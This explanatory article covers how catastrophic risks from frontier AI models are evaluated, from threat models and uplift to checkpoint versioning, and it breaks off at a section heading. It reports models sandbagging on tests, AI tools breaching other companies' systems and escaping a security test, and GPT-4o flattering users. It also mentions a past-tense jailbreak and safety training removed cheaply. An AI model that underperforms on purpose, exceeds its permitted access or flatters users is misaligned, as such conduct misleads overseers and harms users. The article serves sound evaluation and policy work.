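# Difficulties in evaluating catastrophic risks from current frontier AI models

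## What a catastrophic-risk evaluation tries to find out

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them, before release and sometimes after it, for abilities that could contribute to a disaster, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. Government institutes and independent organisations run similar tests. They all want to know how much more likely a catastrophe becomes once the model exists and people can use it. No test measures that, so testers have to estimate the risk of an event that may never occur from how the model performs on tasks under conditions they have chosen.

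A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available at the time, as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were at the end of 2025. *Catastrophic risk* is the chance of harm on the scale of mass casualties or very large economic or social damage, such as a man-made epidemic could cause. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, so an unlikely event can still be a large risk if it would kill enough people.

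A *threat model* is an account of who could cause which harm, by what steps, and where the AI model would matter. For example, a person with basic scientific training, working alone, might use a model to get past the laboratory failures that would otherwise end an attempt to grow a pathogen. A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do, not what it usually does or what harm follows. Testers might give a model a program with a deliberate security flaw and check whether it can exploit the flaw. *Uplift* is how much better people do with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have. If 30% of novices complete a laboratory task with the model's help and 20% complete it with only a search engine, the uplift is ten percentage points.

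*Safeguards* are the refusals, filters, monitoring and access rules meant to stop harmful use of a deployed model. For example, classifiers can screen users' requests and the model's answers for material on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) gives this example in its post introducing version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for handling catastrophic risk.

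### From a test score to harm

A high score on a test of a seemingly dangerous capability leads to a catastrophe only if a series of other conditions all hold. For example, a criminal group might want to black out a large region with the help of a model that may be good at finding software flaws.

1. The model has the ability: it can find and exploit the sort of flaw that grid software contains.
2. The test brings that ability out, so that the testers learn of it.
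3. The group can use the ability. Its members have access to the model and know enough to put it to work.
4. Safeguards fail to stop that use.
5. The group actually tries.
6. The other steps of the plan succeed: nobody notices the intrusion in time, and the equipment behaves as the attackers expect.
7. Damage follows, on a scale that counts as catastrophic.

A capability test observes only the first two links. The second, whether the test brings out an ability the model has, differs from the others because it concerns what the testers know and plays no part in causing the harm. There is no blackout if the attackers lose interest or the grid operators catch them, but the attackers may still find an ability that the evaluators missed.

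When the concern is that the model itself might cause the harm, the fifth link depends on its tendencies, meaning whether it would try if it could. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats ability and tendency separately for this reason. Showing that a system can complete a task provides little evidence about when it will attempt the task, how reliably it will succeed, or whether its deployment gives it the means to do damage.

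For legal, ethical and safety reasons, testers can't carry out every step that would lead to a catastrophe. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, points out that nobody can check whether an amateur with an AI could build a bioweapon. Testers can check something much narrower, such as whether a model helps an amateur with a multiple-choice exam on making a pathogen.

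Some methods go beyond an exam. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry body's account of its members' practice, describes three. The one that needs the fewest resources compares a new model's scores with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe enough to release. A bottleneck assessment tests the step that experts think most limits an attacker, such as hands-on laboratory skill. In a threat simulation, people work through a large part of the scenario with harmless substitutes, some with the model and some without, which lets evaluators observe part of what the third and sixth links require. Even a simulation differs greatly from a real attack, because the organisers give participants a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, all of which a malicious actor would have to supply alone. No one in the study wants to kill people, so it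 also cannot measure how many people outside it do.

### Ruling a risk out and ruling it in

Evaluators use test scores in two opposite arguments, and the arguments are not equally strong.

A low score can rule out a risk if it shows that the model lacks the ability to help cause the harm. Developers like this argument because it needs no assumptions about criminals' intentions or the strength of filters. But it holds only if a model capable of the real harm would have done well on the test, so the test must be no harder than causing the harm. Suppose testers ask a model to find an unknown flaw in a heavily defended system, and it fails. It might still help an attacker use a well-known flaw against a hospital that has not updated its software in years.

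It also requires that the testers saw the model at its best. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example that is still relevant, though the model is now outdated. On CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software weaknesses, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. Project Naptime then gave the same model a better scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. With it, the model exploited 71% with one attempt each, and all of them with several attempts. The 5% score reflected the limits of the first scaffold, so it would not have justified ruling out a risk.

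Barnett and Thiergart conclude from cases like this that tests can set a lower bound on a model's ability but never an upper one, which would mean that a low score could never rule out a risk. They allow an exception for misuse by people, where evaluators only need to be better than the likely attackers at drawing out the model's abilities. It is plausible that evaluators are better at this than an amateur, particularly if they can test a version of the model that does not refuse requests and the amateur has no such version. It is much less plausible that they are better than a state with its own AI specialists. The evaluators' advantage also mostly disappears if the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, are public or stolen. The exception does not cover a model acting on its own, since it might use abilities that no human tester thought to look for. Evaluators who claim to have ruled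 out a risk therefore have to say which actor the claim applies to.

An evaluation also depends on having found the right bottleneck. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers using expert performance as the threshold in biology. If a novice with the model still performs well below an expert on the key tasks, they conclude that the barrier remains. This reasoning assumes that risk becomes unacceptable only near expert level and that the tasks tested are the ones that matter. The Forum concedes that a model could fail a test of inventing new biological threats and still help a weapons project in a way nobody tested. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating every result as a lower bound and keeping a safety margin above it. This advice is sensible but doesn't settle how wide the margin should be.

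A high score, by contrast, shows that the model has the ability tested, provided the test is sound, and later findings will not overturn that. It does not show that a catastrophe, or even a serious attempt at one, will happen. A model may answer written questions about viruses as well as a virologist does, while the person asking still has no laboratory, materials or bench experience. A high score therefore removes an argument that the model is safe, but showing that it is dangerous also requires evidence about the other links in the chain leading to a catastrophe.

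Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that the company can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests are too weak to show that the risk is high. Anthropic's post calls this a "zone of ambiguity". The company supported a lengthy wet-lab trial to get better evidence, but found those results ambiguous too. Tests of whether a model can do the work of AI researchers have run into a similar problem. In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded in the policy's change log that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the company's threshold for such work, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and relied on judgements "more subjective than we would like".

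### Who runs the tests, and for which outcomes

Developers do most of the testing because they have the model first and can make a version of it that does not refuse. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated a safety framework, a document setting out how the company plans to manage risk as its models improve. The best-known outside testers are the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, and METR, an independent research organisation that measures how well models carry out long technical tasks on their own. METR's RE-Bench tests models on AI research engineering problems and compares their results with those of human experts.

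The British institute's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency, NIST. It has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since August 2024, and MeriTalk reported that it later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, the new agreements let the centre test models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with the safeguards weakened or removed. Access to these versions affects the quality of the evidence because testers are trying to learn what a model can do, and a refusal only shows them that a safeguard worked.

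American testing has since become less transparent. A June 2026 executive order set up a classified assessment of models' cyber abilities, which developers join voluntarily. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently CAISI under a new name, had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

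Most of this work covers three groups of outcomes. Many frameworks list chemical and biological weapons first, usually alongside nuclear and radiological weapons. The typical worry is that a model could let people with modest training do what now takes specialists. For cyber attacks, testers ask whether a model can find weaknesses in software and combine them into a working intrusion, alone or with a person directing it. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Nobody can stage that, so evaluators test for capabilities that would likely contribute to it, such as working autonomously for long periods, doing AI research, and deceiving people or evading oversight.

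Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence up to December 2025, that AI systems still lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. Within eight months, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems, according to Rozen (2026) in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. A breach is less serious than a permanent loss of control, but we cannot assume that the earlier judgement holds for the newer models.

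### The "evaluation gap"

Bengio and colleagues introduced the term "evaluation gap", which others have since adopted, for the general problem that "performance on pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". Tests can err in either direction. They more often overstate a model's everyday usefulness, because real work is messier than a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). For dangerous abilities, Bengio and colleagues worry that tests will understate what a model can do. Models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, and in experiments some have performed below their true level, which is known as sandbagging.

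They trace the gap to three weaknesses in the tests. First, many benchmarks do not measure the ability in their title. In a multiple-choice test, for example, a model can often reach the right answer by a shortcut. Second, even when a benchmark measures a real ability, its scores predict behaviour poorly. In one experiment, researchers trained models further to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Third, no set of tests can anticipate every way of using a model. For example, researchers have got past safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

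These examples come mostly from ordinary use, so they are good evidence that the gap exists but weak evidence of its size for weapons or power grids, where there is less data. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that most assessments examine a single model in isolation, although real systems increasingly combine several interacting models, and that few evaluations go beyond basic probing to involve a representative number of people.

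One difficulty is that the model keeps changing. Developers often test a snapshot from partway through training and then continue to alter the model, and after release users add tools that the testers never had. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), models now advance from week to week, while a large study with human participants can take months to plan, run and analyse. Anthropic had this problem with its wet-lab trial, because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

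The model's abilities are also hard to bring out, and even competent testers can miss some by overlooking basic techniques. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had not had the model reason step by step or taken the best of several attempts, though it thought the resulting error was probably small. Such omissions nearly always make a model look weaker than it is.

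An evaluator who judges the danger only by a model's capability score will overstate it if the real obstacle to causing harm is a shortage of materials or of people willing to act, and will understate it if the model helps in a way that the threat model left out.

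## Specifying the actor, the route and the harm

Evaluators write the threat model before they choose tests, because it determines what they test and what they can conclude from the scores. Members of the Frontier Model Forum usually start with a broad area such as biological weapons. They then work with specialists to write scenarios based on past attacks and the capabilities they expect models to have, and design tests to fit those scenarios. If a scenario has the wrong attacker or leaves out a step, even a well-run test will measure the wrong thing.

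### Building a threat model

A threat model starts with an outcome and its size, and developers differ widely on how large a harm must be to count as severe. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compared the published policies of twelve companies. OpenAISets the threshold at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's threshold is more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, counting only harm from weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. A chemical attack that killed 500 people and injured few others would therefore meet xAI's threshold but not OpenAI's. Google DeepMind refers to "severe harm" without defining it.

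The next step is to name the actor and what that actor already has, such as training, money, a laboratory or access to the target. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests run on twelve commercial models, describes its attacker unusually explicitly. The attacker has a general scientific education but no specialist training or laboratory, and can question a commercial model repeatedly. *FUSE* excludes physical work and models that act on their own for long periods. Its results therefore concern what such a person could get from a model in writing, and would be a poor guide to what a virologist could do with the model.

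Evaluators then list the steps between the actor's starting position and the harm, and ask experts which step stops most people. This bottleneck varies between plans. As the Forum points out, helping someone build a weapon differs from helping someone steal one, so a test of weapon-building knowledge reveals little about whether a model could help with theft.

The AI model enters the analysis only at this step. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, asks whether the model weakens the bottleneck and what changes as a result. The actor might work faster, attack on a larger scale, fail less often, hide better or need less expertise. Evaluators also have to record which human and physical obstacles remain. CSIS also asks whether the same ability helps defenders, which is easy to forget. In a competition run by DARPA, the US military's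 research agency, AI systems found 18 previously unknown software vulnerabilities and produced patches for 11.

Meta's framework has a fairly complete example. The outcome is an automated break-in at a large company that has installed every security update and uses multi-factor authentication. The steps include entering the network, finding sensitive data, gaining higher privileges and moving from machine to machine. The AI model would do all this quickly, or for much less than the service costs on the black market. The warning sign is a model that can solve hard hacking exercises as reliably as a professional. But the scenario doesn't specify an attacker, so it is unclear whose chances of success the model would improve.

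### Ladders, gates and marginal risk

CSIS explains the relation between actor and model using a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. Its height represents how hard that point is to reach, not how bad the harm would be. The ladder is everything the actor can use to get there. Every actor, whether a criminal gang, a university laboratory or a government, starts with some rungs in place. An AI model can add rungs by writing code or working out why an experiment failed. But if the actor still lacks enriched uranium, the model's explanation of how to enrich uranium does not close that gap.

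The ladder comparison is flawed because it treats an actor's requirements as interchangeable, when extra knowledge often cannot make up for a missing material. Evaluators who count how many requirements an actor has met may conclude that the actor is close to being able to cause the harm, even if the one still missing is the one that has stopped everyone else.

The quantity of interest is *marginal risk*, the risk that the model adds beyond that from existing tools. For a single scenario, it equals *p′C′ − pC*, where *p* and *C* are the probability and consequences of the harm without the model, and *p′* and *C′* are the same quantities with the model. A model that reproduces textbook content adds little marginal risk, even if the text looks alarming in a test report.

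A model's estimated added risk depends on which existing tools it is compared with. If ten companies release equally capable models in the same month, each can say that its model adds almost nothing to the other nine, although the ten together may have added a great deal. Stelling and colleagues found clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks that allow this sort of comparison. Anthropic's policy of May 2025, since replaced, said that if a rival developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because the extra risk attributable to it would be small. The extra risk from one company's decision may be small, but it doesn't measure the total danger people face. An evaluator can avoid this problem by comparing every model with a fixed baseline, such as search engines and textbooks, and reporting the comparison with rival models separately.

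### One model in three pairs of hands

If a model can answer written questions about virology as well as a specialist and suggest why an experiment went wrong, but cannot do physical work, its effect depends on who is using it.

| Actor | Already has | What the model adds | What still stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | General education and the internet | Explanations, a written plan, help with problems the novice can describe | A laboratory, materials, manual skill, and the judgement to notice bad advice |
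| Trained biologist | Manual skill, judgement, often a laboratory | Knowledge from neighbouring specialties, quicker troubleshooting | Restricted materials, colleagues who may notice, unfamiliar techniques |
| State laboratory | Specialists, equipment, materials and official cover | Mostly speed | The government's decision to go ahead, and fear of discovery or retaliation |

The state laboratory is the most likely to succeed if it tries. The model probably improves the biologist's chances most, because the biologist may lack only one or two things and the model can supply some of them. Novices far outnumber both. Calling the model "high risk" or "low risk" for biology does not show which of these comparisons the evaluators had in mind.

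Some new abilities benefit only better-equipped actors. CSIS describes work published in August 2026 in which researchers used AI models to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300 of these genomes and recovered 16 working viruses. The work required experts, specially adapted models and extensive laboratory screening, so it hardly helps a novice build a weapon, but it could help a well-resourced laboratory or a skilled insider.

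Evaluators therefore disagree about which actor to study. Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and the biosecurity researcher Cassidy Nelson complain that AI companies focus on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglect states and terrorist groups. Mauroni quotes them approvingly in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*.

There is a good argument for looking at experts first. Experts know what to ask and can tell a sound answer from a plausible mistake, so they will benefit from a better model before novices do. By the time novices succeed in a trial, people with partial training may have had useful help for a year or more. There is also little historical support for the assumption that attackers will be untrained. People with graduate degrees led the biological programme of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, and the FBI concluded that a senior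 US biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

The reply is that there are far more novices than experts. Suppose a country has 300 million people, 200,000 of them with doctorates in biology, and one person in a million would kill millions if given the chance. That makes about 300 dangerous people in the general population and, on average, 0.2 among the biologists. For the two groups to pose equal risk, a dangerous biologist would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a dangerous novice. That is plausible, since a novice's chance may be very close to zero. The calculation also assumes that experts are no more inclined to mass murder than anyone else, and that they don't join groups that already want to commit it.

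Sandberg and Nelson's *Who Should We Fear More* (2020) offers a way to think about this trade-off. In their risk-chain model, an attacker must complete several independent steps, so the chance of completing the whole chain is the product of the chances at each step. Each of those chances rises along an S-shaped curve with the attacker's power, meaning resources and skill. Power follows a power-law distribution, so weak attackers are common and strong ones rare.

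The number of steps in an attack strongly affects who is most likely to carry it out. As a simplified example, suppose a weak actor has a 10% chance of completing each step and a strong actor has a 90% chance. Over five steps, the strong actor succeeds about 59% of the time and the weak actor once in 100,000 attempts, so weak actors would have to be about 59,000 times as numerous to carry out as many successful attacks. Over two steps, they would have to be only 81 times as numerous. Sandberg and Nelson show more generally that a powerful actor is the most likely culprit when the chain is long, but that weaker actors can quickly become more likely as the number of steps falls. When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one mostly determines who succeeds.

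Writers have drawn opposite lessons from the paper. Montague (2023) reads it as arguing that disgruntled students and amateur biologists together make up most of the danger, and notes that one exceptionally hard step could overturn that conclusion. The paper's abstract supports this reading only when the risk chain is short. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* also puts most of the risk among poorly resourced people, but it assumes that the technology becomes widely available. It attributes the rarity of past bioterrorism mostly to technical limits. In effect, it forecasts that AI will remove steps from the risk chain or make them easy.

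The disagreement is thus largely about how many hard steps remain. Experts have not settled it, and GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* describes much debate, especially over lone attackers. For now, a novice trial cannot replace a study of trained people. If a developer can run only one of the two, the study of trained people is likely to give the earlier warning.

### Cyber attacks, biology and loss of control

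A cyber attack takes place almost entirely on computers, so evaluators can have a model carry out the real steps against a practice network. CSIS gives another reason why cyber risks are arriving sooner than others: developers train models heavily on skills that are easy to check automatically, such as coding. It cites a May 2026 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete alone has been doubling every few months. The test may still be easier than a real attack, since a practice network often has no staff watching it, but evaluators observe most of the steps in an attack.

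Evaluators observe much less of the route to harm in biology, because somebody must still obtain materials and do the bench work. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts using a model did much better at writing a feasible protocol, and a separate laboratory trial in which AI made no significant difference to whether participants finished the work. Some barriers also lie outside the model and the user, such as screening of orders by companies that make DNA. A threat model that assumes this screening is reliable understates the risk if it is patchy. The US government's updated screening framework was due in August 2025 and was still unfinished a year later.

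Nuclear weapons present the highest physical barriers, and no chatbot can provide centrifuges or fissile material. But CSIS points to research arguing that AI could help a state that already has scientists and a civilian nuclear industry by assisting with tasks such as design calculations and procurement, and might make a secret programme harder to detect. A test with novices would be almost useless for assessing this threat.

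In loss of control, the model is the actor. Its resources are the computers, passwords, tools and permissions that people have given it, and whatever else it can obtain with them. Evaluators cannot look up these resources as they might for a terrorist group, because the developer decides what the model is given and can change it overnight by connecting the model to a new system. They also need evidence about how the model tends to behave. The gap between a cyber threat and loss of control can be small, as when OpenAI's models broke out of a security test in July 2026 and into another company's systems.

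### Bottleneck tests and simulations

Once the scenario is written down, evaluators can test the bottleneck alone or simulate a long stretch of the route. The Forum describes a rough order of assessments. For a model well behind the frontier, a comparison with an older model already judged safe is usually enough. If that comparison is inconclusive, a bottleneck assessment checks whether the model lacks some skill the attacker would need. If no identifiable bottleneck remains, a threat simulation may be the better way to estimate the risk and check whether the planned safeguards would be adequate. In practice, developers often run several of these assessments at once.

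A bottleneck assessment suits a route that experts understand well. Current methods take between a few days and a couple of weeks, which fits a release schedule. The result is reliable only if the bottleneck and the threshold for passing are well chosen. The Forum admits that one of the hardest parts is deciding what level of performance would meaningfully help an attacker.

A simulation is useful when experts cannot agree on the limiting step in a route, because participants can get stuck at any step and evaluators can see which one. Simulations are very expensive. The Forum suggests that developers might run them periodically to learn about the risk from AI in general, rather than for every release. The results can improve the cheaper tests. For example, if novices fail at a step that experts thought was easy, evaluators can write a bottleneck test for it.

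A simulation can make a model look safer than it is. A small trial can miss a real effect by chance, and a model that fails to help in one scenario might help in a slightly different one. Giving participants a laboratory and a clear goal makes them more likely to succeed, but it does so with or without the model, so it doesn't necessarily exaggerate the model's contribution.

### How threat models go wrong

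The most obvious failure is to miss a route to harm. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) describes this as the central limitation of current risk analysis, since analysts cannot assign a probability to a catastrophe they have not imagined. It also warns of the "Lucretius problem", the habit of inferring future dangers only from past ones. As a remedy, it proposes systematically generating and refining catastrophic scenarios. This should produce a longer list, but nobody can say how much of the danger it would still miss.

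Some of the missing routes are conventional attacks. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to treat these as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and to hire terrorism experts. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of West Point's counterterrorism centre, lends this some support by arguing that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt, and that many of the threats analysts anticipate remain hypothetical. A bombing can kill more than a hundred people, but xAI's threshold would not count it because it involves neither a weapon of mass destruction nor a cyber attack. A threat model limited to exotic weapons may therefore overstate the risk from pathogens and leave out an attack that people are more likely to attempt.

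Even when evaluators test the right route, they can misjudge which step would stop an attacker, who might combine models that were tested separately. The Forum gives the example of one model that is good at generating ideas but poor at working out the details, and another with the opposite strengths. Neither would pass the assessment alone, but a person with access to both might succeed.

Secrecy makes such mistakes harder to catch. A detailed account of how to cause a disaster could help someone do it, so companies have a legitimate reason to withhold parts of their threat models. But outside experts then cannot point out routes or obstacles that the company has overlooked. Confidential review by independent specialists would help catch both kinds of oversight. Among the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined, only Anthropic's mentioned outside validation of its threat models,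 and only for the security of the model itself.

Finally, the threat can change after the list is finished. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, reports that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, has integrated AI into its fighting and daily operations. A threat model that assumed such groups had no experience with AI would now be wrong, although these uses are far from a catastrophic weapon. Ten of the twelve developers scored 10% or less for monitoring changes outside the model, such as attackers' growing abilities. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%.

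Stelling and colleagues, who published the audit in December 2025, scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% if it met the highest standard. For risk modelling, Meta scored 41%, xAI 31%, and the others between 4% and 29%. Meta earned its score by describing threat scenarios and the causal paths that might lead to each outcome. xAI set out five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon, and no other company had published a risk model of this kind in its framework. No company gave its risk models scores for probability or severity. All twelve companies scored between 0% and 10% for finding kinds of risk that are not yet on the list.

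These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do better or worse in practice. xAI, for example, scored only 5% on measures to reduce risk, and it released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework had promised to share test results. The auditors work for SaferAI, which helped write one of the frameworks, from the Emirati company G42, and they describe their standard as aspirational. They also scored an Anthropic policy that the company replaced in February 2026. Still, harsh marking is unlikely to explain the whole industry's near-zero scores for finding new risks.

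### Can the list ever be complete?

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that when a developer concludes a model is safe because it failed tests of dangerous abilities, the developer assumes that the evaluators' threat models cover every relevant route to harm and that nobody could cause the harm without the abilities tested. If someone could cause it another way, failing the tests is weak evidence that the model is safe. They want regulators to make developers publish these assumptions and justify them to outside experts, and to halt development if the justification is inadequate.

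Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators could keep ahead of amateurs in finding routes to harm, as in drawing out a model's abilities, but would struggle to keep ahead of states, whose capabilities are secret. An autonomous model could find routes that no human would think of. In their companion paper, they imagine a language model that has also learned from genetic data and notices biological threats that people have missed. They currently see no way to justify a claim that evaluators have identified every route such a system could find.

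A safety argument doesn't need a complete list of routes if many routes share the same difficult steps. Someone who wants to release a pathogen must obtain it and physically work with it, whichever plan they follow. If those steps remain hard, they also obstruct plans that the evaluators never considered. A simulation also helps, because it can show whether people complete a route without assuming in advance which step will stop them. If terrorists do prefer cheap and familiar methods, most of them will not search very widely for new ones.

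This reply works reasonably well for poorly equipped attackers in biology. It is weaker in cyber security, where there are many ways into a network and few physical obstacles, and weaker still when the attacker is a state. It hardly applies to an autonomous model, because nobody has identified the bottlenecks it would face. So Barnett and Thiergart seem right to ask for a written justification, though a developer could give a decent one for only some actors.

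Researchers can test a threat model by deriving predictions from it. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack may happen. In Pazzanese's interview *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), co-author Stephen Casper defines a major event as a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. He took these figures from laws on frontier AI. He expects the attackers to use either an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter, or a closed model with poor safeguards.

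An attack through a well-protected closed model would refute that expectation and show that evaluators had trusted safeguards too much. But the expectation can be refuted only if people agree beforehand on what counts as poor safeguards. Otherwise, anyone could defend it by calling the safeguards poor because the attack succeeded.

Evaluators can test a threat model without waiting for a disaster by making smaller predictions, for example that novices using the next model will still fail at a particular harmless laboratory task. If the novices succeed, the evaluators have misjudged the bottleneck and can correct the threat model.

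## Settling which version of the model a result applies to

An evaluation score applies to the configuration that evaluators tested, meaning the model's weights, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), tools and filters on the date of the test. People who read the score later often know only the product's name, and developers tend to keep the name while they change the product. In GPT-4o's first year, OpenAI made five major updates to the version in ChatGPT, all under the same name.

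European law also treats a changing model as a single model. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template policy for developers, quotes European Commission guidelines under which a model's life begins with its main training run and all later development by the same company belongs to the same model. This makes sense for assigning responsibility, but someone who hears that "the model" passed a test still doesn't know which version passed.

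### Four kinds of change

A developer can change the weights by training the model further or by switching to another *checkpoint*, a copy of the weights from one point in training. New weights can alter what the model knows, what it can do and what it refuses, and some behaviours may not improve even when the average score does. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) note in *RADE*, a proposal for judging deployed AI systems as a whole, that behaviour can drift from one release to the next even as general ability rises. Evaluators therefore have to repeat the tests to find out whether the old results hold for the new weights.

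The developer can also change parts of the system other than the weights, including the system prompt, the tools, the model's memory of earlier conversations, how long it reasons before answering, and the filters on its output. Many products have a router, which sends each request to one of several models. If the router passes hard chemistry questions to a stronger model, a test of the weaker one doesn't show what help a user can get. Abbas and colleagues therefore want evaluators to test the whole system. They also point out that a system near the limit of its computing capacity may shorten the text it considers or switch off a checking step. Heavy use could therefore change the configuration even when the developer hasn't released an update.

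Outsiders make changes too, and the developer may never hear of them. A better scaffold can reveal abilities the model already had, as Project Naptime's did with GPT-4 Turbo. If the weights are public, anyone can train them further, merge them with another model or build an agent around them. Toh and Jain (2026) argue in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that an evaluation of the original model therefore does not apply to these modified versions. They cite researchers who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200.

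That argument is strongest for results about refusals. If evaluators measured a model's abilities on a version that did not refuse, their result still applies to a copy whose refusals someone has removed, because removing them teaches the model nothing new, but it may not apply to a copy that someone has trained on specialist virology data.

Finally, the risk from a model can change because the world changes. If an attack succeeds once in a hundred attempts and each attempt costs $1,000 in computing, a success costs $100,000 on average. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, a success costs $10,000, which many more criminals can afford. Users also become more skilled at getting what they want from a model. Better defences, however, can reduce the risk. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted the serious software vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations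 recorded, and found 262% more in May 2026 than in the 2025 baseline. The rise came after Anthropic gave companies its Claude Mythos Preview model to help secure their software. Once these organisations fix a flaw and their customers install the fix, the same model has less to exploit.

Risk can therefore rise even if the weights don't change. The developer may add a tool or relax a filter, an outsider may publish a better scaffold, computing may get cheaper, or users may get better at using the model. Any of these can happen even if the developer correctly says it has not retrained the model.

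### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on two cyber ranges, practice networks where a model must carry out a long attack by itself. "The Last Ones" has 32 steps and ends with control of the whole network. "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system. According to the technology news site The Decoder, AISI reported in April 2026 that a checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. It did not complete Cooling Tower, but AISI cautioned that this did not show the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections.

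A month later, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a paper by AISI staff, confirms that the two reports covered different checkpoints and that the newer one was the first model to solve both ranges from start to finish.

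Both checkpoints were called Mythos Preview, which confused the public debate. Some people argued that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found that this was roughly true of the early checkpoint, on which testers had run some of the benchmarks, but Anthropic's partners had been using the stronger checkpoint since 7 April. On an index that combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, the stronger checkpoint was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (uncertainty range 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months), so the ranges overlap somewhat.

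AISI's ten attempts per range are weak evidence on their own that the two checkpoints differ. If both had the same chance of completing The Last Ones, a gap of three or more successes would appear about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result is more informative, because three completed attacks show that the newer checkpoint can carry out this attack, whatever the older one could do. Most of the evidence that the newer checkpoint is much stronger overall comes from the other benchmarks.

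### The GPT-4o update that passed its checks

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was markedly sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI described what had gone wrong in a post the following week, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it had liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead with the update.

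OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked helpful. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which seems to have weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. On 27 April the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. Within a few days, users of "GPT-4o" therefore got the new weights with the old prompt, then the new weights with a new prompt, and then the old weights again.

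A tendency far more harmful than chatbot sycophancy could go undetected in the same way if nobody had a test for it. Developers write many of their checks in response to faults they have already seen, so an update that introduces a new fault can pass all of them.

### How identical answers can hide different models

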